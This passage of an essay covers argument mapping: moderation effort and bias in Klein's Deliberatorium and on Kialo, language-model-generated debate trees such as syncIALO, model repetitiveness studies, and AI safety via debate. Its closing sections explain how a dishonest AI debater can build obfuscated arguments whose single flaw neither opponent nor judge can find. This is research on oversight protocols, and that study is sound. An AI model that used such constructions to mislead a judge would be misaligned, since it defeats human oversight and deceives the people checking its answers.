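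Klein's two company examples show that harvesting can take a lot of work even when nobody asks for a map. The team that summarised Intel's forum on organisational health spent about ten minutes on each of its 1,000 posts, which Klein suspected was longer than many of them took to write. At Google, 3,000 employees had about 50 submissions each to sort, yet the company finished nine months behind schedule. At Intel's pace, 50 submissions would take one person just over eight hours. Both companies intended to use the contributions from the start, so in their case the work of harvesting clearly belongs in the comparison.

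Even if the time spent harvesting ideas from the Italian forums is counted, the maps' advantage depends on the unit of measurement. The maps took 32 minutes of staff time per idea and the forums 34, which is practically the same. The forums took more time in total because they had far more ideas to sort. The maps took less than half as much staff time per argument because each of their ideas came with more than twice as many arguments as a forum idea.

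Moderators' hours also exclude the time participants spend sorting, which they do when they split and place their own posts. If this took each of the 152 map users an extra 15 minutes over the three weeks, it would add 38 hours, nearly as much as the moderation. An organiser may be happy to shift that work onto volunteers who would rather not do it. The volunteers' lower ratings of the map suggest that they noticed the extra work.

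### Maps without moderators

*The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) describes a later trial that used no moderators in either condition. Over 400 people, nearly all in Britain, discussed eight newspaper articles on a forum, and a similar group of over 400 discussed them on the Deliberatorium. The Deliberatorium users wrote 812 posts and the forum users 915, so the map format reduced output by only 11%.

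Klein used a Google tool to score each post from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or unreasonable comments that might make people leave. The average was 0.14 on the map and 0.19 on the forum, and posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum. The scoring is crude, and Klein cites a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" that the tool rated almost harmless. But scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain such a consistent difference, unless map users were better at hiding their rudeness.

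In the Italian trial, toxicity on the maps was about half the forums' level, but moderators had read every map post before anybody else could, so their presence might have kept people polite. The later trial suggests that the format itself calms people. Klein's explanation is that people in a forum exaggerate to get noticed before newer posts bury theirs, whereas on a map each point keeps its place.

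Klein does not report how many of the 812 posts were in the right place. If the error rates from Naples applied, between 120 and 270 would have had the wrong label or position. The true number could well be higher, since the Naples students improved with moderators' guidance and these users had none. Moderators may therefore matter more for keeping a debate organised than for keeping it civil.

### Measuring where attention is needed

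Checking new posts doesn't improve the parts of a map where nobody posts. In *DCLA Meet CIDA*, Buckingham Shum, De Liddo and Klein (2014) report consulting five organisations that host online discussions about social problems. The hosts said that most participants respond without taking in what others have written, and that few people get a good overview of the debate. One said that the hardest part of managing a platform was showing people what was going on.

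Klein proposed attention-mediation metrics, numbers that software computes from the map and its users' activity to help people decide where to go. *CATALYST* (Klein, 2014), a presentation for a European research project of that name, describes four metrics, with three audiences in mind. Authors want to know where they can do the most good, managers want to know which problems to deal with, and customers, who will use the results, want to know which parts are good and complete.

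Maturity measures how developed a part of the map is, based on its shape. For the Italian data, Klein worked on an algorithm based on the number of ideas and rebuttals and the depth of the arguments. A question with one idea and no arguments would score low, and authors could go there to help. A question with several well-argued ideas might be ready for harvesting. But a metric based on shape cannot distinguish a settled point from a neglected one.

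The groupthink metric looks for a discussion that has settled on a few ideas too early. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If n ideas receive amounts of attention x₁ to xₙ, with an average of x̄, the coefficient is

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of ideas. If four ideas for improving the buses get 25 views each, all the differences are zero and so is G. If free buses get 70 views and the other three ideas get 10 each, G is 360/800, or 0.45. The maximum for four ideas is 0.75, when one idea gets all the views. A manager who saw a high value could send readers to the neglected ideas, although the crowd may have ignored them because they were bad.

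Groundedness is how well the arguments support an idea. The software estimates it with belief propagation, which passes degrees of confidence along a network. Users' ratings of the arguments at the bottom affect the scores of the claims above them, and so on up to the idea. If readers love the idea of free buses but rate every pro low and an unanswered con high, the idea is popular but poorly grounded. Klein's 2007 design applied similar reasoning to individual users. When a user voted for an idea despite having rated the arguments against it most highly, the system could point out the conflict and let them reconsider.

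The last metric, for balkanization, reduces each user's ratings to two numbers and plots them as a point on a chart, so people who rate the same posts similarly end up close together. Separate clusters of points suggest that the community has split into camps, while a single cloud suggests that it is mixed. If drivers and bus passengers formed two clusters, a manager could show each group the arguments the other had rated most highly.

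Some of Klein's designs would have opposite effects on where readers go. In the 2007 version, Klein proposed larger type for posts with a lot of activity, which would attract even more readers to the busiest branches. That may help a group finish a promising discussion, but it would make thin branches thinner. A list of immature branches would instead draw readers away from the busy branches and towards the thin ones.

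The metrics were also hard to use. *Project Testbed* (Parent, De Liddo and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in early tests had difficulty interpreting such abstract signals, so the team added more directly useful ones and improved how it displayed the rest. A volunteer can act on "Nobody has answered this con" straight away, but might not know what to do about a Gini coefficient of 0.45. Groundedness and balkanization also depend on ratings, which were scarce in the Kialo data. Two users who have rated none of the same posts cannot be compared directly.

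### The power to hold a claim back

Moderators often can't judge a post's structure without affecting the argument, although the honest-broker rule assumes they can. Even a moderator with no opinion about buses makes decisions that help one side, because where a con goes determines which claim it attacks, and a wrong merge can remove one of a side's arguments.

Moderators with strong opinions are a greater worry. Klein listed biased and incompetent editors among the risks in 2007. After the Italian trial, Klein, Spada and Paulson acknowledged that they could not be sure how far the moderators' views had affected the maps. Participants had a way to raise concerns, but nobody used it. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants can't see other people's pending posts and so would not know what was missing.

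The owners and administrators of a Kialo debate accept or reject suggested claims, and may well have views on the thesis themselves. Suppose a visitor to the bus debate suggests the con that the national grant ends after two years, and an administrator who supports free buses rejects it for lack of evidence. Lack of evidence is a legitimate reason to question a claim on Kialo, but many accepted claims have no evidence either. This one rejection keeps the grant claim it opposes justified and the free-bus thesis standing.

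A single rejection seldom proves bias, but a long record of rejections might. Suppose an administrator accepts 80 of 100 suggestions that help the thesis and 60 of 100 that hurt it. If the administrator were even-handed and the suggestions equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 cases. With 20 suggestions on each side and the same acceptance rates, it would occur about once in six. Most Kialo debates are too small to supply 200 suggestions, so an auditor would usually have to combine one administrator's decisions from several debates. The auditor would also have to consider whether one side's suggestions were worse.

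Klein's remedy for the Deliberatorium was to let other people judge the moderators, as the technology news site Slashdot does. Users there review samples of moderators' decisions, and the results help determine who may moderate. The same idea could work on Kialo if rejected claims stayed visible on a separate page, with the reason and the name of whoever rejected them. Reviewers could then check the rejections, and visitors could see whether somebody had already suggested the con about the grant.

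A platform could also require a second opinion before rejecting a claim, preferably from someone who takes the other side on the thesis. This would add work only for claims the first moderator wanted to reject. Publishing everything immediately and tidying up later would limit gatekeeping further, but readers would see duplicates and misplaced claims before moderators caught them.

### What software can take over

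Some kinds of moderation don't require understanding the arguments. *Achieving parity with human moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford platform for video discussions in rooms of 5 to 15 people. The software prompts people who have not spoken for a while, and when somebody proposes moving to the next topic, it checks whether the others agree. Simple rules are enough to manage turns and time, but moderating an argument map requires a person or program that can tell what a post is about.

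Klein's slides roughly rank the tasks on a map by difficulty. Splitting text into points and labelling them is easy, while organising the points into sensible categories is "a skilled art". Labelling should therefore be among the first jobs to automate. Even the small model that Penzo and colleagues trained could usually tell pros from cons when it was given the claim above it in the tree. Current models are far more capable, and wrong labels were a typical fault in Naples, so a model that flagged doubtful labels to authors before they submitted their posts could spare moderators many simple corrections.

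Placement has proved harder. On the Management Innovation eXchange, a reader asked Klein whether software could suggest where a post belongs. Klein replied that he had tried this and switched it off, because it missed too many of the right places and was not accurate enough. He planned to improve it by using the shape of the tree, since people often attach a new post below one they have just read or written. Embeddings have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Klein wrote that they could mostly automate the detection of repeated points, which is optimistic given the false alarms large trees produce. Errors matter less when suggesting a place, because the software can offer five candidates and let the author choose.

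A model could also screen posts, so that moderators read only the doubtful ones. If 150 of 1,000 posts have a fault, the rate that Naples reached by the end, and a model catches 80% of the faulty posts and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones (both invented figures), moderators read 205 posts and 30 faulty ones go straight into the map. Screening at such rates looks attractive where other users can easily move or relabel a post later. It is less attractive if the model may also reject posts, since a mistake then removes a claim that no reader has seen. A model's systematic errors also recur in every debate that uses it, whereas a biased administrator affects only their own debates.

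The most time could be saved after the debate. In 2012 moderators spent 160 hours turning the Italian forums into maps. A language model can draft such a map in minutes, and if people could check and correct the draft in less than 39 hours, the forums would have taken less work than the maps even with a full harvest. Participants could have used the format they preferred. But they would have argued without seeing the map, and so without its main benefits during a debate, which are spotting gaps and finding out what others have already said.

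## What happens when language models write the tree

Moderators in Naples could keep up because 220 students produced only about 170 posts a day. A language model that takes three seconds per claim would write that many in less than nine minutes, and it could continue without breaks. Automatic debate generation predates today's chatbots. *High Quality Real-Time Structured Debate Generation* (2020) describes a system, built on a large corpus of tree-structured debates, that generated new debates in real time at close to human quality.

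The table compares writing and reading times for two full trees of depth six, assuming that a human author takes two minutes to write each claim, a model takes three seconds, and a reader takes 15 seconds to read each one.

| Replies per claim | Claims | Human writing time | Model writing time | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,461 | 182 hours | 4.6 hours | 23 hours |
| 6 | 55,987 | 1,866 hours | 47 hours | 233 hours |

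Human authors take eight times as long to write a claim as a reader takes to read it. A model writes a claim in a fifth of the time it takes to read, and one reader would need almost six working weeks to get through the larger tree. Running many copies of the model widens the gap, because they can write all the claims at one level simultaneously. With enough computers, either tree could be ready in six steps of three seconds each.

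The limit is now the reading budget, the number of claims a person can read before having to judge. In an hour, a person can read 240 claims, which is 4.4% of the smaller tree and 0.4% of the larger one. Every claim in a crowd-built tree has had at least one human reader, its author, whereas most claims in a large model-written tree may have had none.

### How syncIALO grows a tree

The largest public collection of argument trees written by language models is syncIALO, from DebateLab, a computational philosophy group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Kialo's terms bar researchers from using its debates without permission, so the group built a substitute. The group's article *syncIAL🍏* (2025) describes a program that imitates a careful person mapping a debate, and the project's code page, *syncialo*, lists the program's steps.

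The program first draws eight random topic tags and has a language model turn them into a topic and then a thesis. After that, it repeats one routine for every claim, such as "Free buses would draw people out of their cars."

1. The model lists the claim's unstated premises, such as that fares are what keeps drivers off the bus, and that buses go where drivers want to go.
2. To write cons, the program picks premises to attack according to how implausible they are. For pros, it picks premises to support according to how plausible they are.
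3. The model takes on a randomly drawn persona, perhaps a nurse who works nights.
4. It writes twice as many candidates as the program needs, and the program keeps the most salient half.
5. The program compares the survivors with existing claims by embedding similarity, to catch duplicates.
6. Each new claim then goes through the same routine, until the tree reaches a maximum depth.

The first syncIALO collection has 1,100 debates and about 616,000 claims. Kialo's users took almost six years to write 720,000. The average syncIALO debate has 560 claims, nearly three times the mean of 204 in the January 2020 crawl of Kialo.

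DebateLab treats the number of replies per claim and the maximum depth as settings. Neither of its descriptions gives the values, but the sizes of the debates allow a guess. In a published excerpt, one claim has two pros and two cons. A full tree with four replies per claim has 341 claims in total if it is four levels deep and 1,365 if it is five, and the average debate falls between the two. However, one debate has 511 claims and another has at least 638. With the same settings and no deletions, all debates would be the same size, so either the settings differ or the duplicate check removes many claims.

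It does not remove all of them. The excerpt DebateLab chose to show readers comes from a debate about whether schools should restrict access to fan fiction and social media. Two of the pros directly under the thesis argue that a restriction would return students' attention to core subjects. They share the title "Focus on Fundamentals", numbered 1 and 2. Only the second has a reply in the excerpt.

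A reader who commented on the article found the same pair, then ran a script to find similar titles in another debate. It flagged ten pairs, including "Crime Deterrent" and "Crime Deterrence". The script could flag distinct claims with similar titles and miss duplicates with quite different ones, so ten is not an estimate of the number of duplicates. The article's author agreed that removing duplicates was important, but worried that such a simple measure might merge claims that were distinct or even opposed. *syncIAL🍏* asks volunteers to help find duplicates.

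### What a fixed depth settles and what it hides

A fixed depth guarantees that the program finishes and lets the designer calculate the largest possible tree in advance. It also removes one cause of thin branches, because the program replies to claims at level 4 just as it does at level 1. But it may also extend a branch to the limit when the claims in it don't need debate. For example, it generates pros and cons for "Only a third of the suburbs have a stop" even if a route map shows whether that is true.

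The last level of a tree like this still consists of leaves, but only because the program stopped. That makes the "justified" label useless in a completely regular tree. Suppose every claim above the last level has at least one pro and one con. The claims on the last level are justified by default, so each claim one level up has a justified con and loses its label. Each claim above that has a pro that has lost its label, so it loses its own too. This continues up to the thesis, which loses its label whatever it is about.

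Real syncIALO trees are less regular, but weak claims near the bottom can still decide the result. Here is the DebateLab excerpt in shortened form:

- Thesis: Schools should restrict access to fan fiction and social media.
  - Con (expression): A restriction limits students' freedom of expression.
    - Pro: Free expression teaches skills for later life.
    - Pro: Free expression encourages critical thinking.
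    - Con (echo chamber): Unstructured expression leaves students talking only to people who agree with them.
      - Con (observer): People don't need to engage with other views where listening works better.
    - Con: Fan fiction rewards unoriginal work.
      - Con: Art can have value without being original.
  - Pro: Students would focus on core subjects.
  - Pro: Students would focus on foundational subjects.
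    - Pro: Foundational knowledge helps students connect ideas.

Under the step-by-step rule, the observer claim defeats the echo-chamber con. That leaves the expression con with no successful attacker, so it defeats the thesis. Without the observer claim, the echo-chamber con would defeat the expression con, and the thesis would win. The observer claim is a generality about listening that has little to do with schools or fan fiction. A human contributor might well have left the echo-chamber con unanswered, but the program had to produce a reply.

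### When to close a branch

Other systems are designed to generate arguments more selectively. *ART* (2026) checks factual claims with a tree of supporting and attacking arguments. The tree could grow without bound, so *ART* stops it at depth two to save computation. *MArgE* (2025) lets the model choose how many arguments to write about each claim, up to three.

The system in *ToE* (2026) gives each claim a reliability score and splits the claim into two to four smaller ones only if the score is below a threshold. Each smaller claim covers a different kind of check, such as whether the source is credible or the numbers are right. This avoids elaborating on points that are already settled. But if the system wrongly gives a claim a high score, it doesn't grow the branch in which someone might have found the mistake.

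Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-of-Debate*, base the decision on the argument itself. Their system compares two scientific papers by having a language model speak for each one. At every point in the tree, which here is a topic instead of a claim, the two sides argue that their paper makes the better contribution, respond to each other and revise their cases. The same model also acts as moderator and answers three questions:

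- Did the arguments progress or bring up deeper ideas?
- Is there an unanswered question worth pursuing?
- Is there a clear winner?

The branch keeps growing until the debate has stalled, nothing useful is open and one side has plainly won, or until it reaches a maximum depth.

This rule strongly favors continuing a branch. Suppose a branch should close, but the moderator has a one-in-five chance on each of the three questions of wrongly giving the answer that keeps it open. If the errors are independent, the branch closes only 51% of the time (0.8³). Without the maximum depth, such a moderator could extend a finished argument by several levels.

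Five researchers judged the summaries that the system wrote for 100 pairs of papers from their own fields. They rated the summaries almost 7% more complete than those of the best simpler method, and 26% better at explaining why a similarity or difference mattered. When Kargupta and colleagues merged the subtopics at each level into one, the completeness score fell from about 95 to 81 out of 100 and the explanation score from 95 to 70, so splitting a debate by topic clearly helped. But the test does not show that the stopping rule helped, because the researchers read only a paragraph per pair and no version of the system used a fixed depth without the three questions.

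Kargupta and colleagues also noticed that when branches went too deep for the evidence, the two sides began proposing future studies or new methods that combined the strengths of both papers. The researchers regard some of these proposals as a source of research ideas, which is fair, but they are no longer comparisons of the papers.

A debate with a fixed number of speeches gives a more natural point at which to stop adding replies. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built TreeDebater for contests in which each side gives two four-minute speeches and a two-minute closing. Before the contest, the system prepares a tree of limited breadth and depth for each of its main claims, with counterarguments below the claim and answers below those. When choosing what to say in the opening speech, it looks three levels ahead because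 three speeches remain in which either side can attack or answer a point.

TreeDebater scores an argument x by assuming that the opponent will choose the best available reply:

f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ × max f_(k−1)(y).

Here f_0(x) is how strong the argument looks on its own, k is the number of levels to look ahead, the maximum covers the counterarguments y directly below x, and γ discounts replies because a speaker may never make them. Suppose γ is 0.8 and "Free buses would cut traffic" scores 0.7 on its own, the objection that most drivers live too far from a stop scores 0.6, and the answer that the city will add stops scores 0.5. With one level of lookahead, the claim's value is 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.22, and a speaker would probably drop it. With two levels, the objection's value falls to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises the claim's value to 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.54.

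Because the formula counts only the strongest counterargument, ten copies of the distance objection would weaken a claim no more than one would, provided they all got the same score. This makes the formula much less sensitive to duplicates than a tally. It still depends on the quality of the starting scores, which come from two small models trained on Kialo's impact votes. The models put arguments in the right impact class 67% of the time for support and 72% for attack.

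Listeners compared TreeDebater's speeches with those of an earlier debating system in the same debates. When both systems used Gemini 2.0 Flash, listeners preferred TreeDebater's speeches in 45% of cases and the earlier system's in 28%. When both used DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 50% and 20%. The rest were ties. TreeDebater also used a simulated audience and a speech timer, so the trees may not account for all of the difference, and the comparison measured persuasion, not accuracy. But the design avoids the difficulty of reading the trees, because listeners only hear a 20-minute debate.

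### How often models repeat themselves

A stopping rule limits the size of a tree, but the tree can still be full of repeats if the model keeps generating the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to a wide range of models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

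These numbers overstate how much the models repeat themselves. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They found that two different ideas for the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a subject, length and tone. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after the correction. Neither team had human answers for comparison.

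This matters for any program that finds duplicates by similarity, because all the replies to one claim share a subject, and a cut-off low enough to catch a reworded copy will also catch many separate points. Wang and colleagues found that TreeDebater's preparation had anticipated more than half of the moves available to it in a debate, but they counted a match at a similarity of 0.8. Some of those matches may also have shared only a subject, although the scores are not directly comparable because the study used a different embedding model.

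*Argument Collapse* provides the missing human comparison for arguments. It compares essays that people wrote for debates in the New York Times and Boston Review with essays on the same questions from five leading models, using equal sample sizes. An argument counts as unique if no other argument in the same group and debate substantially overlaps with it.

| Share of arguments that are unique | People | Models, question only | Models asked to vary |
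|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45–82%, by model |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% | – |
| Supporting arguments under the same main argument, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said the same. The others wrote about topics such as religious purification, advertising and how standards differ between cultures.

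The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates the difference for main arguments. The study reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which hides its less typical ones. The human writers had also been invited by editors, who look for people who disagree in interesting ways, so a crowd on Kialo would repeat itself more. The figures for supporting arguments are better evidence about trees because they compare essays that already defend the same position, much as pros under one claim do. In those figures, the human share is still more than four times as high as the models'.

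Asking a model for several different answers at once helps a good deal, but a typical model still found only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together found 74%, including 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. A tree written by models would therefore be most likely to lack the rare points that justify inviting a large crowd.

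Between 40% and 52% of the models' varied answers, depending on the model, were main arguments that none of the human writers had made. These aren't necessarily filler or discoveries, because each New York Times debate had only about five human writers, who will have missed plenty of reasonable arguments.

### Personas, prompts and sampling

DebateLab hoped that random personas would make its trees more varied. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas produce more varied wording, but that a detailed persona works no better than a rough one. Detailed instructions in the rest of the prompt override the persona and lead to similar answers. Personas may therefore add little variety in a pipeline like syncIALO's, whose prompts already specify which premise to discuss and which side to take.

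Varied wording can also hide a lack of new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, with and without instructions to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet persona, the answers spread over more than three times as many dimensions of the embedding space. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a recognisable idea, but many more answers had none with the persona than without it.

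*Argument Collapse* tested stronger guidance than an invented persona. It gave models a real writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. When the same model wrote for different people, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, twice the share without such guidance but less than half the human share. Models reached 22.9% when simply asked for several varied essays at once. For a tree, this suggests having a model write all the replies to a claim together, with an instruction to make them differ, before building a library of personas.

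Choosing the personas more carefully may still be worthwhile. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) picked or generated varied sets of personas for a creativity test, in which models list uses for objects, and found that this added to the benefit of a better prompt. It is unclear whether the same would hold for arguments, because a reply has to be relevant to the claim above it, while an unusual use for an object only has to be possible.

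Changing how the model picks its words has helped less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely words based on the model's confidence. It reduced extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, when properly analysed, the original tests of min-p show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other sampling methods.

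### The four problems with a model as author

Duplication probably gets worse when a model writes the tree. This is an inference, because researchers have measured repetition between separately written answers, but nobody seems to have published the share of duplicates in a model-written tree. A program can show the model the other replies to a claim and ask for something different, but it can't do this for claims in distant branches that are written at the same time. The syncIALO debate with 511 claims has 510 links, so each claim below the root is attached in only one place, and the model has to write a shared premise again wherever it is needed.

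Finding the copies afterwards takes a long time. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for duplicate detectors, a moderator would need 248 hours to check the false alarms from the tree of 5,461 claims, more than ten times as long as it takes to read the tree. MArgE saves that time by having software merge similar arguments from different models, but some merges may be wrong.

When a language model writes the tree, breadth becomes a setting instead of a social problem. A program can discard half its candidate replies without offending anyone and hold each list to four. But it also has to choose which four to keep, and that choice may favour common arguments. *Argument Collapse* gave six automatic evaluators essays with common arguments and essays with unique ones. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, though one evaluator's preference was too weak to rule out chance.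 If models judge salience with the same bias, which is untested, syncIALO's selection step will tend to remove the bus driver's point about the depot and keep another point about cost. The Good–Turing estimate would not reveal this loss. Applied to a model's claims, it estimates how much new material that model would still produce, and a model can run out of new claims while many human arguments are missing.

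Shallow branches mostly disappear, but unexamined ones become more common. If 1,000 visitors each followed one random path to the last level of the tree of 5,461 claims, each claim on that level would get 0.24 readers on average. In the tree with six replies per claim, it would get 0.02. On Kialo, a short branch is a sign that few people may have examined it, but a model-written branch looks equally thorough whether or not a person has ever opened it. Branch length is more informative in Tree-of-Debate, where a branch ends early if the moderator finds nothing left to argue about.

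Language models remove some of moderators' work and add to the rest. Labelling becomes easier because a program that asks a model for a con can label the reply as one, though it still has to check that the model delivered a con. Where people and models write together, software can label the human contributions. Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues (2025), in *AM4DSP*, trained a small model that distinguished supporting from attacking statements on the discussion platform BCause with a macro F1 of 0.90, but they had not yet tested the feature with users.

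Checks on the tree's shape are also easy to automate, but a language model is the wrong tool for them. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested one on structural faults such as claims that support each other in a circle. It found nearly all of them, but it also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs, sometimes gave different results on identical input, and took much longer than an exact program. If 50 of 1,000 graphs had a fault, about two thirds of the graphs it flagged would be correct. Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact checks first and leaving people only the questions that no other method can settle.

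Those questions include whether a claim bears on the one above it, and a large tree contains thousands of claims. Moderators can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If they find no errors in 300 claims, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the tree's claims are faulty. At a minute per claim, this takes five hours, however large the tree is. But a single faulty claim can reverse the verdict, as the observer claim did in the DebateLab excerpt, and a sample of 300 from a tree of 55,987 claims has only about a 0.5% chance of including it.

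## How AI debate lets a judge check one path instead of the whole tree

A random sample will probably miss a single faulty claim in a large tree, but someone who knows where the claim is can point to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a second AI system to point out such claims.

In AI debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Each statement picks one branch from the tree of possible arguments, and nobody writes out the others.

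On the bus question, the system arguing against free buses might open with the lost fares. The supporter answers that a national grant would replace them, and the opponent replies that the grant ends after two years. If the supporter has no answer, it concedes, and the judge has read four claims, none of them about cars or cycling. On Kialo, the con about the grant ending appears only if someone who knows about it happens to open that branch. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for that con because it loses without it.

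A debater who switches to another line of argument loses, because changing the subject concedes the last objection. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but it keeps the debate on one path. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides chose their best moves. Similarly, one game between strong Go players is evidence about an opening with too many continuations to list. If judges still change their minds after every statement near the end, the debate was too short. Organisers can measure this by asking judges for their opinions during the debate.

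### One false leaf among 4,096

In the tree with four replies per claim and a depth of six, suppose each claim is true only if all four claims directly below it are true. If just one of the 4,096 leaves is false, the thesis is false too. A judge who checks 20 leaves at random has a 20 in 4,096 chance of finding the false leaf, or about 0.5%. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 3,892 leaves, which would take about 16 hours at fifteen seconds each.

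An opponent that knows where the false leaf is can lead the judge to it in six choices. At each level, it picks the one claim out of four that leads to that leaf. The judge reads seven claims, or 25 including the ones the opponent passed over, and has to assess only the leaf at the end of the path.

The number of choices grows slowly even when the tree is enormous. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. One debater states the total for the whole range and for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes 30 choices. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If a circuit of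 a million logic gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits of the debate.

This assumes that the opponent can find the flaw, wants to expose it, and can lead the judge to a leaf that the judge is able to assess. The opponent has a motive because one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge's ability is a bigger worry, because the whole verdict depends on one leaf. A judge who is wrong about one leaf in twenty will get one debate in twenty wrong. The judge must also accept that one false claim is enough to defeat this kind of argument, even if another claim was very convincing. Irving and colleagues thought that people might find this unintuitive and need explicit instructions.

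### How well people judge debates

The best-known experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues gave judges a short time with the passage and one or two rounds of debate, but the debates did not make the judges more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judges and let them question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. These judges did better than judges who heard a single adviser argue for one answer, which might be right or wrong.

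*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attribute the different outcome to longer debates, a wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which mattered. Hiding the text from the judge is also an artificial way to make the debaters stronger. When model judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

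In a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not alter what the judges knew. They recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

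Debate clearly moved some people away from false beliefs, though 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges read all of them. The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge a short exchange, not whether an opponent can find one bad leaf in a large tree.

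### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a consultant claims that free buses would pay for themselves, and supports this with 4,096 forecasts of extra shop sales, one for each street. A similar city tried free buses and lost a lot of money, so the opponent is confident the total is wrong. But the opponent cannot tell which forecast is too high, only that each has a small chance of being wrong, and any forecast the judge picks will almost certainly look fine.

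In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaw is. The opponent can present the other city's losses as an argument of its own, but the consultant can then say that this argument must also contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says that the other's contains an error but cannot find it.

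Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. A debater defending a false claim F picks a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of those two claims is false in formal logic, but nobody knows which. Each can be split again in the same way. After twelve rounds there are 4,096 leaves, and exactly one is false, as in the earlier tree. This time the opponent can only guess which one, so its chance of leading the judge to the false leaf is 1 in 4,096.

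The problem arose in real debates between people about physics questions. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. They could not reliably recognise these arguments by their length, because honest ones were long too. Two honest trees had about 30 claims each with less than half written out. The two sides often disagreed so little about individual leaves that a judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some may have been easier to find than they seemed.

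To a judge, an obfuscated argument looks much like a neglected branch on Kialo. Both contain claims that nobody has challenged, even though some are wrong. The neglected branch lacks readers, so sending people there, as Klein's attention metrics were meant to do, could fix it. But both debaters may have already read every claim in an obfuscated argument, so more readers will help only if one of them knows something the debaters don't.

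Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if it contains many flaws. Later work has mostly focused on robust arguments.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim it thinks the estimator has misjudged and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a leaf, which the judge assesses. If the prover is right about the direction of an error, it earns points in proportion to the error's size, and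 the estimator loses the same number.

In the obfuscated tree, the estimator can say that exactly one of the first four claims is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with a false thesis but don't show where the flaw is. If the estimator continues this way down to the sixth level, it will give each leaf a 4,095 in 4,096 chance of being true. The judge checks the leaf the prover chose and probably finds it true. The estimator was off by only 1/4,096, so the prover earns almost nothing.

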